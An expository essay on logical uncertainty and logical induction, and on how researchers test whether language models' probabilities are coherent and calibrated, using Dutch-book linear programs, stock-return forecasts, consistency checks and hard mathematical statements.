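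Such answers are hard to score. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a mathematician in 1993 who says that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves (a family of cubic curves) without a property called modularity. This was a reasonable answer. Now that the theorem has been proved, "then 1 = 2" follows just as validly, but most mathematicians would prefer the first answer. Because the theorem is true, no one can ever check the two answers against a case where it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor answers such questions well. Benson-Tilsen's scheme for training traders to predict counterfactuals has the same difficulty.

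Researchers can measure how accurate an ordinary credence about a digit of π is. But when they turned to decision theory, they took up the questions about logical uncertainty where there is the least to measure by experiment.

### Whether an ideal needs experiments

Defenders of the theory as it stands judge an ideal by its theorems and the confusions it removes. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit. Ten further properties from their list of seventeen followed from the criterion that it be hard to exploit, and they take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. They compare this result to how one rule against Dutch books supports all of ordinary probability theory.

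The theory also settled what was possible in principle. One reviewer had asked for natural examples in which MIRI's methods gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not, and Soares offered the axioms of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner that treats them as independent and gives each a 90% chance of being true gives the first hundred together a chance of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. It gives all of them together a probability of 0, so it can never calculate probabilities conditional on the axioms, because that would mean dividing by 0. A logical inductor avoids this because the probability it gives to the whole set stays above a fixed positive number. Before such proofs, a reasonable person could have doubted that any computable method had this property along with the others.

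Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, defended this kind of work in an email that Soares published with his replies. Yudkowsky thought progress in AI safety consisted mainly of conceptual clarity, which meant stating a problem so precisely that people could see it was unsolved. He expected methods that work in real systems to come much later.

Sceptics answer that there is little reason to trust a theory that guides no measurement. The professor who worried about short runs also saw no reason to think the paper's properties were the right ones for people who make real decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that nobody knows exactly what would count as a satisfactory solution, which is why they started from a list of properties that seemed desirable. Proving that the properties follow from the criterion doesn't show that a reasoner with an hour to think should care about them.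 This matters because any finite record of credences is compatible with the criterion.

The two camps are partly judging different things. The proofs settle whether computable reasoning about arithmetic can combine learning, coherence and self-trust, which experiments could not do. But the proofs show almost nothing about whether the theory helps anyone build or assess a reasoner.

### When a model fails

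Suppose a language model gives 60% probability to a conjecture and 60% to its denial. A defender of logical induction could say that the fault is in the model and not the theory, just as a forecaster who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain does not refute probability theory. This defence is correct if the theory is a norm, meaning a claim about how one ought to reason.

But the same defence prevents the theory from gaining any credit when a model does well. Let H be the hypothesis that the theory deserves trust and E the event that a model passes a test. By the laws of probability,

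P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

Suppose someone starts with 50% for H, thinks the model is equally likely to pass or fail, and would stay at 50% after a failure. The equation becomes 0.5 = 0.5 × P(H given E) + 0.25, so P(H given E) is also 0.5. Anyone who says in advance that a failure would not count against the theory must therefore accept that a success would not support it.

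Other findings can count against a norm. Its requirements might be impossible to meet together, as when Gaifman's requirement of certainty about universal claims proved incompatible with computability and coherence in the limit. Reasoners that follow the norm more closely might also end up with worse beliefs, in which case it fails to serve its purpose. Experiments can show whether the norm is useful only if a researcher adds a falsifiable claim about actual systems.

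One such claim is that capable systems come close to the criterion. Soares gives a reason to expect something like this, arguing that an advanced AI system would be under pressure to correct irrationalities in its reasoning because they get in the way of its goals. But the pressure depends on the errors hindering the system. A model that states 60% for a claim in one conversation and 60% for its denial in another is usually no worse off.

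Comparing the guaranteed profits that weaker and stronger models offer a bettor would be a misleading test of how well they handle uncertainty, because stronger models know more of the answers. Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and a strong one knows 95. Both give 100% and 0% to a claim and its denial when they know the answer, and 60% to each when they don't. A bettor who sells a model one share in the claim and one in its denial, each paying $1 if true, makes 20 cents on every unknown question, or $10 against the weak model and $1 against the strong one. The strong model looks ten times more coherent, yet it handles uncertainty no better. A fair test would compare the two on claims that neither can settle.

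The other empirical claim is that coming closer to the criterion improves accuracy. For a single pair of claims, part of this is provable. If a system has credence a in a claim and b in its denial, let s = a + b − 1 be the excess, and subtract s/2 from each. The two credences then add up to 1, and the Brier score for the pair falls by exactly

s²/4,

whether the claim is true or false. With 60% in each, s is 0.2 and the gain is 0.01, which is the difference between 0.26 and 0.25 in the example about rain.

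The gain is certain but small. If a system gives 90% to a false claim and 30% to its denial, the repair changes these to 80% and 20%, and the score improves from 0.65 to 0.64. Almost all of the error comes from favouring the false claim, which a coherence check cannot detect. The system could also become coherent by moving to 100% and 0%, but its score would worsen to 1. Accuracy therefore depends on how a system becomes more coherent, and a formula applied afterwards, a change in training and longer reasoning may have different effects.

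Consistency checks also take computing time that a system could use to look for a proof or a counterexample. A useful experiment would give one copy of a model extra time to reconcile its credences and another copy the same extra time to try to prove or disprove the claims, then score both once the answers are known. If the second copy did better, the norm would still describe ideal reasoning, but engineers would have little reason to make systems follow it.

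## Testing whether a language model's probabilities are consistent

A researcher can test whether the probabilities a language model assigns to open conjectures are coherent before anyone settles the conjectures. The researcher asks the model for the probabilities of several claims with known logical links, treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and computes the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. De Finetti proved that this profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

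### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n claims. The researcher lists every combination of true and false that the known links allow, and each combination counts as a world. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in world j, and 0 if it is false. The bettor buys bᵢ shares in claim i, or sells shares if bᵢ is negative. A share costs pᵢ and pays $1 if the claim is true, so the bettor's profit in world j is

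b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The bettor chooses the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible, subject to

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Without this limit, a bettor with any guaranteed profit could double it by doubling every stake. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a whole family of functions that includes the zeta function, so it implies the ordinary one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the generalized hypothesis and 0.80 to the ordinary one, and a bettor can trade shares at those prices that pay $1 if the hypothesis is true. The bettor sells a share in the generalized hypothesis, buys one in the ordinary hypothesis and is 5 cents ahead. If the hypotheses are both true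 or both false, the two shares pay the same amount and the bettor keeps the 5 cents. If only the ordinary hypothesis is true, the bettor collects another $1. The generalized hypothesis can't be true if the ordinary one is false, so the bettor always gains at least 5 cents.

These bets use two shares. The limit on stakes lets the bettor trade only half a share of each, which reduces the guaranteed profit to 0.025. The smallest change that would make the credences coherent is also 0.025, which moves both to 0.825. The largest guaranteed profit under this limit always equals the smallest such change. If some coherent credences differ from the model's by at most d, then a bettor's average profit according to those credences is at most d per dollar staked, so no bettor can guarantee more. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, shows that some set of bets guarantees a profit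 equal to the smallest such d.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this linear program to forecasts of stock returns. They picked 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They gave a model each stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Cutting the scale at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

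In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third but fall short by 3.34 percentage points. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each of the first two events and sells a third of a share in the third event gains 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

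The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making the Mistral model's 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

Stock returns allow a nearly fair test of how models handle uncertainty, because neither a weak model nor a strong one can work out tomorrow's price. But some of the models finished training after the test period and might have seen the outcomes. Memorized outcomes would count as perfectly coherent, so those models' scores could be too high.

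GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were less consistent when the questions had more logical links. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about sets of eight events involving two stocks. The joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events in some sets but not in others. The guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher in the sets with this extra link, and about 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days. This matters for mathematics because a conjecture may have dozens of known consequences.

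The test also works on events that nobody can check yet. For questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

### When the links are mathematical

Andrews and Sarkar knew every link between their events because they built the events from the same four ranges. In mathematics, the links are theorems, and the researcher has to decide which to include. Including every theorem would bring back the demand for logical omniscience. The fairest links are those the model can recognize immediately, such as the link between a claim and its denial or between a general conjecture and a special case. A researcher who wants to use a deeper theorem can state it in the question, so that the bettor doesn't profit merely from knowing more mathematics.

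Including a false link is worse than leaving out a true one. If a researcher wrongly believes that A implies B, the linear program will find a Dutch book against a model that gives A the higher probability, even when it is reasonable to do so. Leaving out a true link only adds worlds, which can lower the measured incoherence but never raise it. Links with published or machine-checked proofs are therefore the safest.

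If an implication between two claims is only conjectured, the researcher can ask the model for the probability of the implication too. For example, if a model assigns 85% to A and 90% to "A implies B", it assigns 15% to A being false and 10% to the implication being false. B is true in all other cases, so the model must assign B at least 75%. A probability of 80% for B is therefore acceptable. If the implication were proved, B would need at least 85%, and 80% would expose the model to a Dutch book.

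The same reasoning applies to a long proof. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a theorem by the philosopher Ernest Adams, which says that the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. If a proof has ten steps, and each uses one new lemma that the model believes with 99% confidence, the model must give the conclusion a probability of at least 90%. Otherwise, someone betting against the model at its own probabilities could guarantee a profit.

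Checking all the consequences of a large set of claims can be infeasible. Thirty logically independent claims have 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of true and false. Deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy therefore limits each bettor to small groups of claims, such as a claim and its denial, or two premises and their conclusion. The calculation stays manageable for a fixed group size, but a model may pass every small check and still be incoherent overall.

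### What incoherence proves about calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 conjectures an average probability of 60%, and gives their denials an average of 60% too. If a share x of the conjectures is true, then a share 1 − x of the denials is true, so the true shares add up to 100%. The model's two averages add up to 120%, so their errors must total at least 20 points. We can work this out without proving or disproving any of the conjectures.

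In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) works out the largest calibration error that anyone can prove in this way. Calibration applies to each stated probability, not just the overall average, so a model can be miscalibrated even when its averages seem right. In Kato's example, a model gives a claim and its denial four equally common pairs of probabilities: 0% and 50%, 100% and 50%, 0% and 75%, and 100% and 25%. The claim and the denial each average 50%.

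Suppose the model is right whenever it gives a claim 0% or 100%. Then the denials it rates at 75% are all true and those it rates at 25% are all false. The model is 25 points off on half of the denials and correct about the claims, so its average error over both kinds of question is 1/16. Assigning the answers differently changes which questions have errors, but Kato proves that no assignment brings the average below 1/16. An auditor who instead measured how far each pair was from coherence would get an average of 3/16, which is three times the calibration error of this kind that the evidence proves.

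A model can be incoherent on individual claims and still be well calibrated. Suppose half the numbers in a test are prime. A model answers correctly with certainty when asked whether a number is prime, but says 50% when asked whether it is composite. Its answers to both questions are perfectly calibrated, yet they are incoherent because the two probabilities never add up to 100% for any number. A model that gives 100% to every false conjecture and 0% to its denial is perfectly coherent, despite being wrong each time. A lower bound of zero on calibration error therefore means only that the test has found no error.

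Kato ran a preregistered study with four predictors and two public text-classification data sets. Seven of the eight combinations went on to the main test, and all seven had positive lower bounds on the calibration error, from 0.029 to 0.194. Each bound applies to a weighted average over a group of linked questions, so it doesn't show which question the predictor answers badly. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the groups are independent draws from one source. A collection of famous conjectures doesn't meet this assumption, but the simple argument about 100 conjectures and their denials doesn't depend on it.

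### Whether consistent models are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistency could serve as a proxy for accuracy before a forecast's outcome is known. They ran ten kinds of consistency check on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One required the probability of a claim to be no higher than that of its consequence, as in the Riemann example. They then compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions about real events that were settled after the models were trained.

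Their bettor trades with a market maker whose payments depend on the logarithm of the price, so errors near 0 and 1 allow larger profits. If a claim is given a probability of 50% and its denial 60%, the bettor can make a profit of about 0.01. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also have a sum that is 10 points away from 100%, but by the same formula they allow a profit of about 0.057.

More consistent forecasters were more accurate overall. For some checks, such as whether the probability of "P and Q" equals the probability of P times the probability of Q given P, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was above 0.9. Other checks gave little information about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that scored worse than a constant 50%, so the result applies only to models with some forecasting skill.

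The pattern was similar for the 15 models in the stock experiment, whose rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.914, although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Part of this correlation follows from how accuracy was measured, because the Brier score penalizes incoherent credences. More capable models may also be both more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other.

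Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. Their program asked the forecaster related questions and adjusted its answers until a bettor could no longer profit from the differences between them. The answers became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not on other checks, and they became no more accurate.

This is consistent with the proof that removing incoherence improves the Brier score, because the proof is about the total over all the linked claims. Suppose a model gives 90% to a true claim and 30% to its denial. Subtracting 10 percentage points from each improves the average score from 0.05 to 0.04, but worsens the score on the true claim from 0.01 to 0.04.

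Inconsistency may be more useful as a warning that a particular answer is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, under which the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. Coherence differed by a factor of about 4.5 between the best and worst models. Models were persistently incoherent only on certain items, which was a sign that they were wrong about those items.

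Extreme confidence can make a model's incoherence harder to detect. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a reasoning model two-step questions, along with easier versions that supplied the answer to the first step. A correct answer to the full question implies a correct answer to the easier one, so confidence in the easier answer should be at least as high. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model violated this rule on 31% of questions. When they asked the model to state its confidence, it violated the rule on only 4.9%, because it stated near certainty on almost every question. A model that gives every conjecture 99% would also pass many checks, but it would fail one that asked about the conjectures' negations, because it would give those 99% too.

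### What the 2026 papers take from logical induction

The new measurements rest on de Finetti's theorem about finite sets of bets, which is much older than logical induction. Andrews and Sarkar do not cite logical induction. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposed using the linear program to evaluate and train language models, mentions logical induction in a footnote as a related criterion for a different setting, so the connection is an analogy.

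Dragonevskiy takes more from logical induction. He credits Garrabrant and colleagues with the idea of judging a reasoner by whether limited traders can exploit it, and applies that idea to small, fixed groups of claims. His theorems come from the geometry of coherent probabilities and from probability logic, not from the logical induction criterion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty but does not test it.

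None of these papers tests the logical induction criterion itself, and finding a Dutch book on one occasion could not test it. The criterion rules out only unlimited profits by efficient traders, so a logical inductor could give the Riemann hypotheses credences of 0.85 and 0.80 on one day.

The criterion also rules out faults that the linear program can't detect, such as giving each digit of π a 7% probability of being a 7, which is coherent but mistaken. The linear program uses only the links that a researcher has entered, whereas the deductive process in logical induction eventually supplies every theorem.

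A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve its prices from day to day, but a researcher could have it reason at greater and greater length and see whether the guaranteed profit shrinks. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since *Latent Coherence* found that persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of a model's reasoning.

Training can reduce inconsistency, at least in small models. Dragonevskiy trained a language model against a bettor that looked for Dutch books. The profit from bets on claims and their denials fell by a factor of about 100, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. A model can prevent any such profit by assigning 50% to every claim. Adding a reward for calibration on questions with known answers solved this problem without reducing accuracy. The experiment shows that a finite set of traders can be useful in training, which was part of what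 Garrabrant and colleagues had hoped, but this training does not make the model a logical inductor.

### Whether the numbers are credences

A Dutch book shows that a set of numbers is incoherent. To conclude that a model's beliefs are incoherent, we must also assume that the model has degrees of belief and that the numbers measure them accurately. Matta and colleagues point out that a failed check means that the beliefs are incoherent, the method of measurement is unfaithful, or both.

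In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who say a model is 75% confident usually mean it literally. They find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Other researchers have trained small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the model carries information about truth, though not necessarily as a degree of belief in each claim.

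Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods measure them. A researcher can ask a model to state a percentage, but the model generates its reply by random sampling and might have given a different one. Asking many times and counting the answers reduces this problem, but the frequencies depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 75% and "no" 25% at a temperature of 1, then "yes" has 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and 63% at a temperature of 2. The user chooses the temperature, so these differences can't reflect different beliefs.

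Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 is a natural choice because developers typically use it in training, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's confidence in it. The wording of a mathematical question might make one answer common for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

The third method reads the probability of the token "yes" directly. But the probability that the model will produce a word is not the same as its credence in a claim. The model might also have answered "sure" or "absolutely", and even if we add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, it's unclear how to count "probably". Two questions with the same meaning can also give different token probabilities, and Keeling and Street know of no principled way to choose between them.

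Measurements support their doubts. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by an average of 29 percentage points when the researchers read the probabilities from the first token, and by 12 points when the model stated them. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both a statement and its denial under the first-token method. If the model has a single credence in each statement, at least one of the two methods fails to measure it.

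Irrelevant remarks also change the results. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from an imaginary user to their stock questions. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the guaranteed profit, as did a remark about having had coffee that morning. A user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had one of the largest effects, and some irrelevant details increased incoherence by a factor of about ten. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the answers were identical on all five attempts. These results show that the model's answer depends on more than the claim and the evidence. They don't prove that it has no beliefs, since a person who is swayed by a stray number still has them.

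Dragonevskiy offers an explanation based on how language models learn. Suppose half the writers in a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A question in the first group's style makes an assertion more likely to follow. If the model gives the claim 70% in that style and 30% in the other, it may be predicting both groups perfectly. But a bettor can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents and sell the same bet for 70, making 40 cents either way, because the truth of the claim doesn't depend on the style of the question. More training text of the same kind would not remove the difference.

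Models are much more consistent when they answer related questions in one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on sets of linked forecasting questions. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book in more than half of the sets. When the questions were asked in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. In the stock experiment, asking about all 14 events at once brought GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence close to zero.

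Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but do not keep the same beliefs from one conversation to the next. However, a model that can see it earlier gave a conjecture 85% can subtract to get 15% for the denial, even if it has no stable opinion about the conjecture. Asking the two questions in separate chats is therefore a better test of whether the model has a persistent credence. A single chat is better for testing whether it can reconcile its answers.

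Whether a belief lies behind the number makes no difference to a bettor or anyone else who relies on it. The test evaluates the model, its settings and the wording of the question together. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each set of questions, since nobody has shown that a model playing two different forecasters should agree with itself. For mathematical conjectures, a researcher should also fix the wording in advance, try several paraphrases, and measure how much the answers vary when the same question is repeated. Li and colleagues measured this variation for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its denial differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeated answers would explain.

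## Testing calibration on mathematical statements that can be checked

A model's probabilities can pass every consistency check and still be far from the truth. To measure how far, a researcher needs statements with known answers. The model must also be unable to work out those answers in the time allowed, or the test will only measure how well it calculates.

Such statements are easy to produce when a calculation is much harder to reverse than to perform. For example, a researcher picks two 300-digit primes at random, multiplies them, and gives the model only the product N and the statement "the smaller prime factor of N ends in 3". The researcher knows the answer, but nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers of this size. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so a sensible credence is 25%. The last digit of N doesn't help, because the smaller factor could still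 have any of the four endings.

The researcher can also run a slow program for a billion steps and ask the model what the program printed. The model must not have access to a computer, since it could then run the program itself.

### Credence in a statement and confidence in an answer

Most studies of calibration in mathematics measure a model's confidence in its own answer rather than its credence in a given statement. For a yes-or-no question, the two measures can be converted into each other, since a credence of 30% in a statement amounts to 70% confidence in the answer "no". But when a question has many possible answers, the model picks the one it rates highest, and that rating is likely to be too high because picking the highest of several imperfect estimates favors overestimates, as in Q-learning. A model could therefore be overconfident in its own answers even if its credences in statements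 chosen by someone else were right on average.

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same general-knowledge questions and answers, presenting each answer once as the model's own reply and once as the user's. The models' confidence in answers presented as their own was 18 points higher on average when they stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when they chose a phrase such as "very high". Researchers who want to measure a model's credences in statements should therefore present the statements without attributing them to the model.

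*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the probability that a given answer is correct, including one the model proposed, from the probability that the model can answer the question. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the model's abilities, so a model could be 99% sure that it can't factor N and still give a 25% probability that the smaller factor ends in 3. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that a model expected to resolve 62% of 87 problems but resolved only 10%. That result measures the model's forecast of its own success and gives no information about its credences in the statements themselves.

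### Results on settled mathematics

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on a broad range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The larger models were well calibrated when they saw the options in a suitable format, and a few worked examples improved calibration further. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predicted chance of success rose, as it should, when a mathematical word problem came with a helpful hint, but the predictions were poorly calibrated on kinds of task that were not in the training data.

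In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. They used its success rate on each type of problem as the correct confidence, so an easy problem could be assigned low confidence because it belonged to a hard type. This training target is a crude version of the requirement that credences match the rate at which similar claims are true.

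They then tested the model on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions but 21% on the training questions, so a model that had only learned to state low confidence would do badly. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for always stating the confidence level that had worked best in training. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the constant confidence level scored 0.153, so training gave the model no advantage over the constant there.

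More recent work has tried to infer a model's confidence from the probabilities of individual tokens. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models with three to eight billion parameters on more than 2,000 short mathematical problems. They grouped answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the proportion correct in each group, and took a weighted average of the gaps, called the expected calibration error.

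The probability of the final answer's tokens was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, because the reasoning before it had already fixed the answer. A model that has mistakenly written "12 × 7 = 94" is almost certain to give 94 as its answer. Averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution gave a lower calibration error for every model and data set, though the difference was within the margin of error in some cases. A correction fitted to as few as 50 solved problems often worked, but one fitted to one data set did not always work on another.

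*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) came closer to a test on statements by asking models whether one equation implies another in every magma. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, with no further rules. For example, x·y = y·x does not imply (x·y)·z = x·(y·z), because averaging two numbers satisfies the first equation but not the second. The Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration, has settled about 22 million implications of this kind.

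Without extra guidance, GPT-OSS-120B recognized 82.6% of 195 true implications but only 38.0% of 205 false ones. Cázares recorded verdicts, not credences, but calibrated credences can be calculated from these figures. The model answered "true" about 288 times and was right 161 times, so the calibrated credence that an implication was true was 56% after a "true" verdict. After a "false" verdict, it was 30%. Treating every verdict as certain would give a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Using 56% and 30% would give 0.24.

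Cázares raised accuracy on these 400 problems from 60% to 79% with a carefully designed prompt, but the same prompt did worse than no guidance on the competition's official benchmark. Calibration results also apply only to the family of questions tested because, as Matta and colleagues point out, a model can be perfectly calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly calibrated on some part of it.

### How reasoning length changes confidence

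Studies report seemingly opposite effects of longer reasoning on calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), models became better calibrated as they reasoned for longer, although they rarely stated a confidence below 55%. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence about climate statements rose from 6 to 21 percentage points when its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. But that test used experts' own confidence levels as the correct answers, so it measured agreement with experts on empirical questions.

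*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that deeper reasoning made calibration worse on questions that a model answered wrongly at every depth. The calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because every answer to these questions is wrong, the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. Any reasoner that grows more confident as it thinks will therefore look worse calibrated on them, even if it is well calibrated overall.

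Comparing long solutions with short ones is misleading too, because models write more when a question is hard. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and lower confidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that some apparent signals of correctness largely reflect length. When a researcher keeps only the solutions with high token probabilities, much of the benefit comes from keeping the shorter ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a researcher has to set the reasoning budget and ask about the same statements at each setting.

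### How many statements a test needs

A mathematical statement is already true or false, so its outcome is not random. Drawing statements at random from a large family introduces chance, which lets a tester assign a probability to a finite record of forecasts. The logical induction criterion does not provide that probability.

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.8 to each of 100 statements drawn this way. If it is calibrated, the proportion of true statements has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. An actual rate of 0.7 is only 2.5 standard errors below 0.8. A researcher who calls the model miscalibrated when the observed proportion is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.8 will therefore fail to detect an actual rate of 0.7 about one time in three.

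Detecting this gap nine times out of ten takes about 190 statements. A gap of 5 percentage points takes about 720, and a gap of 2 points about 4,300. These numbers are for a single level of credence, so testing a model that spreads its credences over ten levels takes about ten times as many statements for the same precision at each level.

Expected calibration error is especially misleading in small samples, because random positive and negative gaps between credence and accuracy don't cancel. With 100 statements spread evenly over ten levels of credence, a perfectly calibrated model will have an expected calibration error of about 0.10 on average through chance alone. With 1,000 statements, the error will still be about 0.03. Researchers should compare a model's error with the error that a simulated, perfectly calibrated model would get from the same credences.

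Statements with related answers also provide less information than independent ones. If 1,000 statements come in groups of ten, and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is as large as it would be for about 270 independent statements (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). This matters for the 22 million implications between equations, which all come from a list of 4,694. A sample that uses no equation twice can contain at most 2,347 pairs. Asking about the same statement 50 times measures the model's credence more precisely, but still provides only one true or false outcome.

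### Learning an unfamiliar frequency

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies suggests a test of whether a model can learn how often similar statements are true when it can't settle them individually. Digits of π would make a weak test, because a model can reproduce "10%" from its training text. Researchers need a new family of statements whose frequency of truth isn't in that text.

One such family uses a rule that takes a whole number and, a million times over, squares it, adds a fixed constant, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed prime near 10^18. The rule then applies a randomly generated yes-or-no formula to the last 40 binary digits of the result. The nth statement is that the rule gives "yes" when it starts with n. A computer can check a statement in less than a second, but a model without tools can't carry out a million steps.

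The model is given the whole rule, so its uncertainty is purely logical. It can't easily work out the proportion of "yes" answers, because there are about a trillion possible patterns of 40 binary digits. The researcher can measure that proportion to within about a tenth of a percentage point by running the rule on a million starting numbers. Nobody could prove that the answers are pseudorandom, but the researcher can check for simple patterns, such as a higher rate of "yes" answers for even starting numbers.

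Suppose the proportion is 37%. The researcher asks for the model's credence in the first statement, reveals the answer, and goes on to the next. After t answers, of which k were "yes", a reasoner that began with no opinion about the frequency should give the next statement a credence of

(k + 1) / (t + 2).

If 6 of the first 20 answers were "yes", the formula gives 7/22, or about 32%. Even after 100 answers, the observed proportion has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a model that then assigns a probability of 42% may have learned as well as possible. Unlike the theorem, the formula indicates how quickly a model should learn.

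Researchers have already run the same test with coins. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models often start with a poor guess about a coin's bias but update it roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 flips, one at a time, of coins that came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They compared the models' predictions with the formula above. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

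The coin experiments can also serve as a control if the researcher shows a second copy of the model the same sequence of answers but describes them as tosses of a biased coin. If both copies give similar credences, the model treats mathematical facts it can't work out roughly as it treats chance events. If it is accurate about the coin but gives 95% or 5% to the mathematical statements, it is probably relying on its own failed attempts at calculation.

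In a harder version, the answers follow a hidden pattern. Suppose 60% of the statements about multiples of 3 are true and 25% of the others are, so that about 37% are still true overall. A model that assigns 37% to every statement is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is 23 points too low for multiples of 3 and 12 points too high for the rest. After 300 answers, the difference between the two groups is about six standard errors, so a careful reasoner could have found it. The researcher should choose the pattern in advance and use many rules with different frequencies, so that a lucky first guess doesn't count as learning.

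Because the researcher knows the true frequencies, each credence can be compared directly with the frequency instead of being scored against a single true or false answer. A credence of 50% when the frequency is 37% raises the expected Brier score by 0.13², or about 0.017. Detecting such a small increase would take many outcomes, but the direct comparison shows the error of 13 percentage points immediately.

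### Whether credences run ahead of proof

A logical inductor eventually learns to assign sensible probabilities to statements long before the deductive process proves or disproves them. A researcher could look for something similar in a language model by asking for its credence in a statement before any reasoning, then again after 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of reasoning. The researcher would score each credence against a proof or counterexample that the model has not seen.

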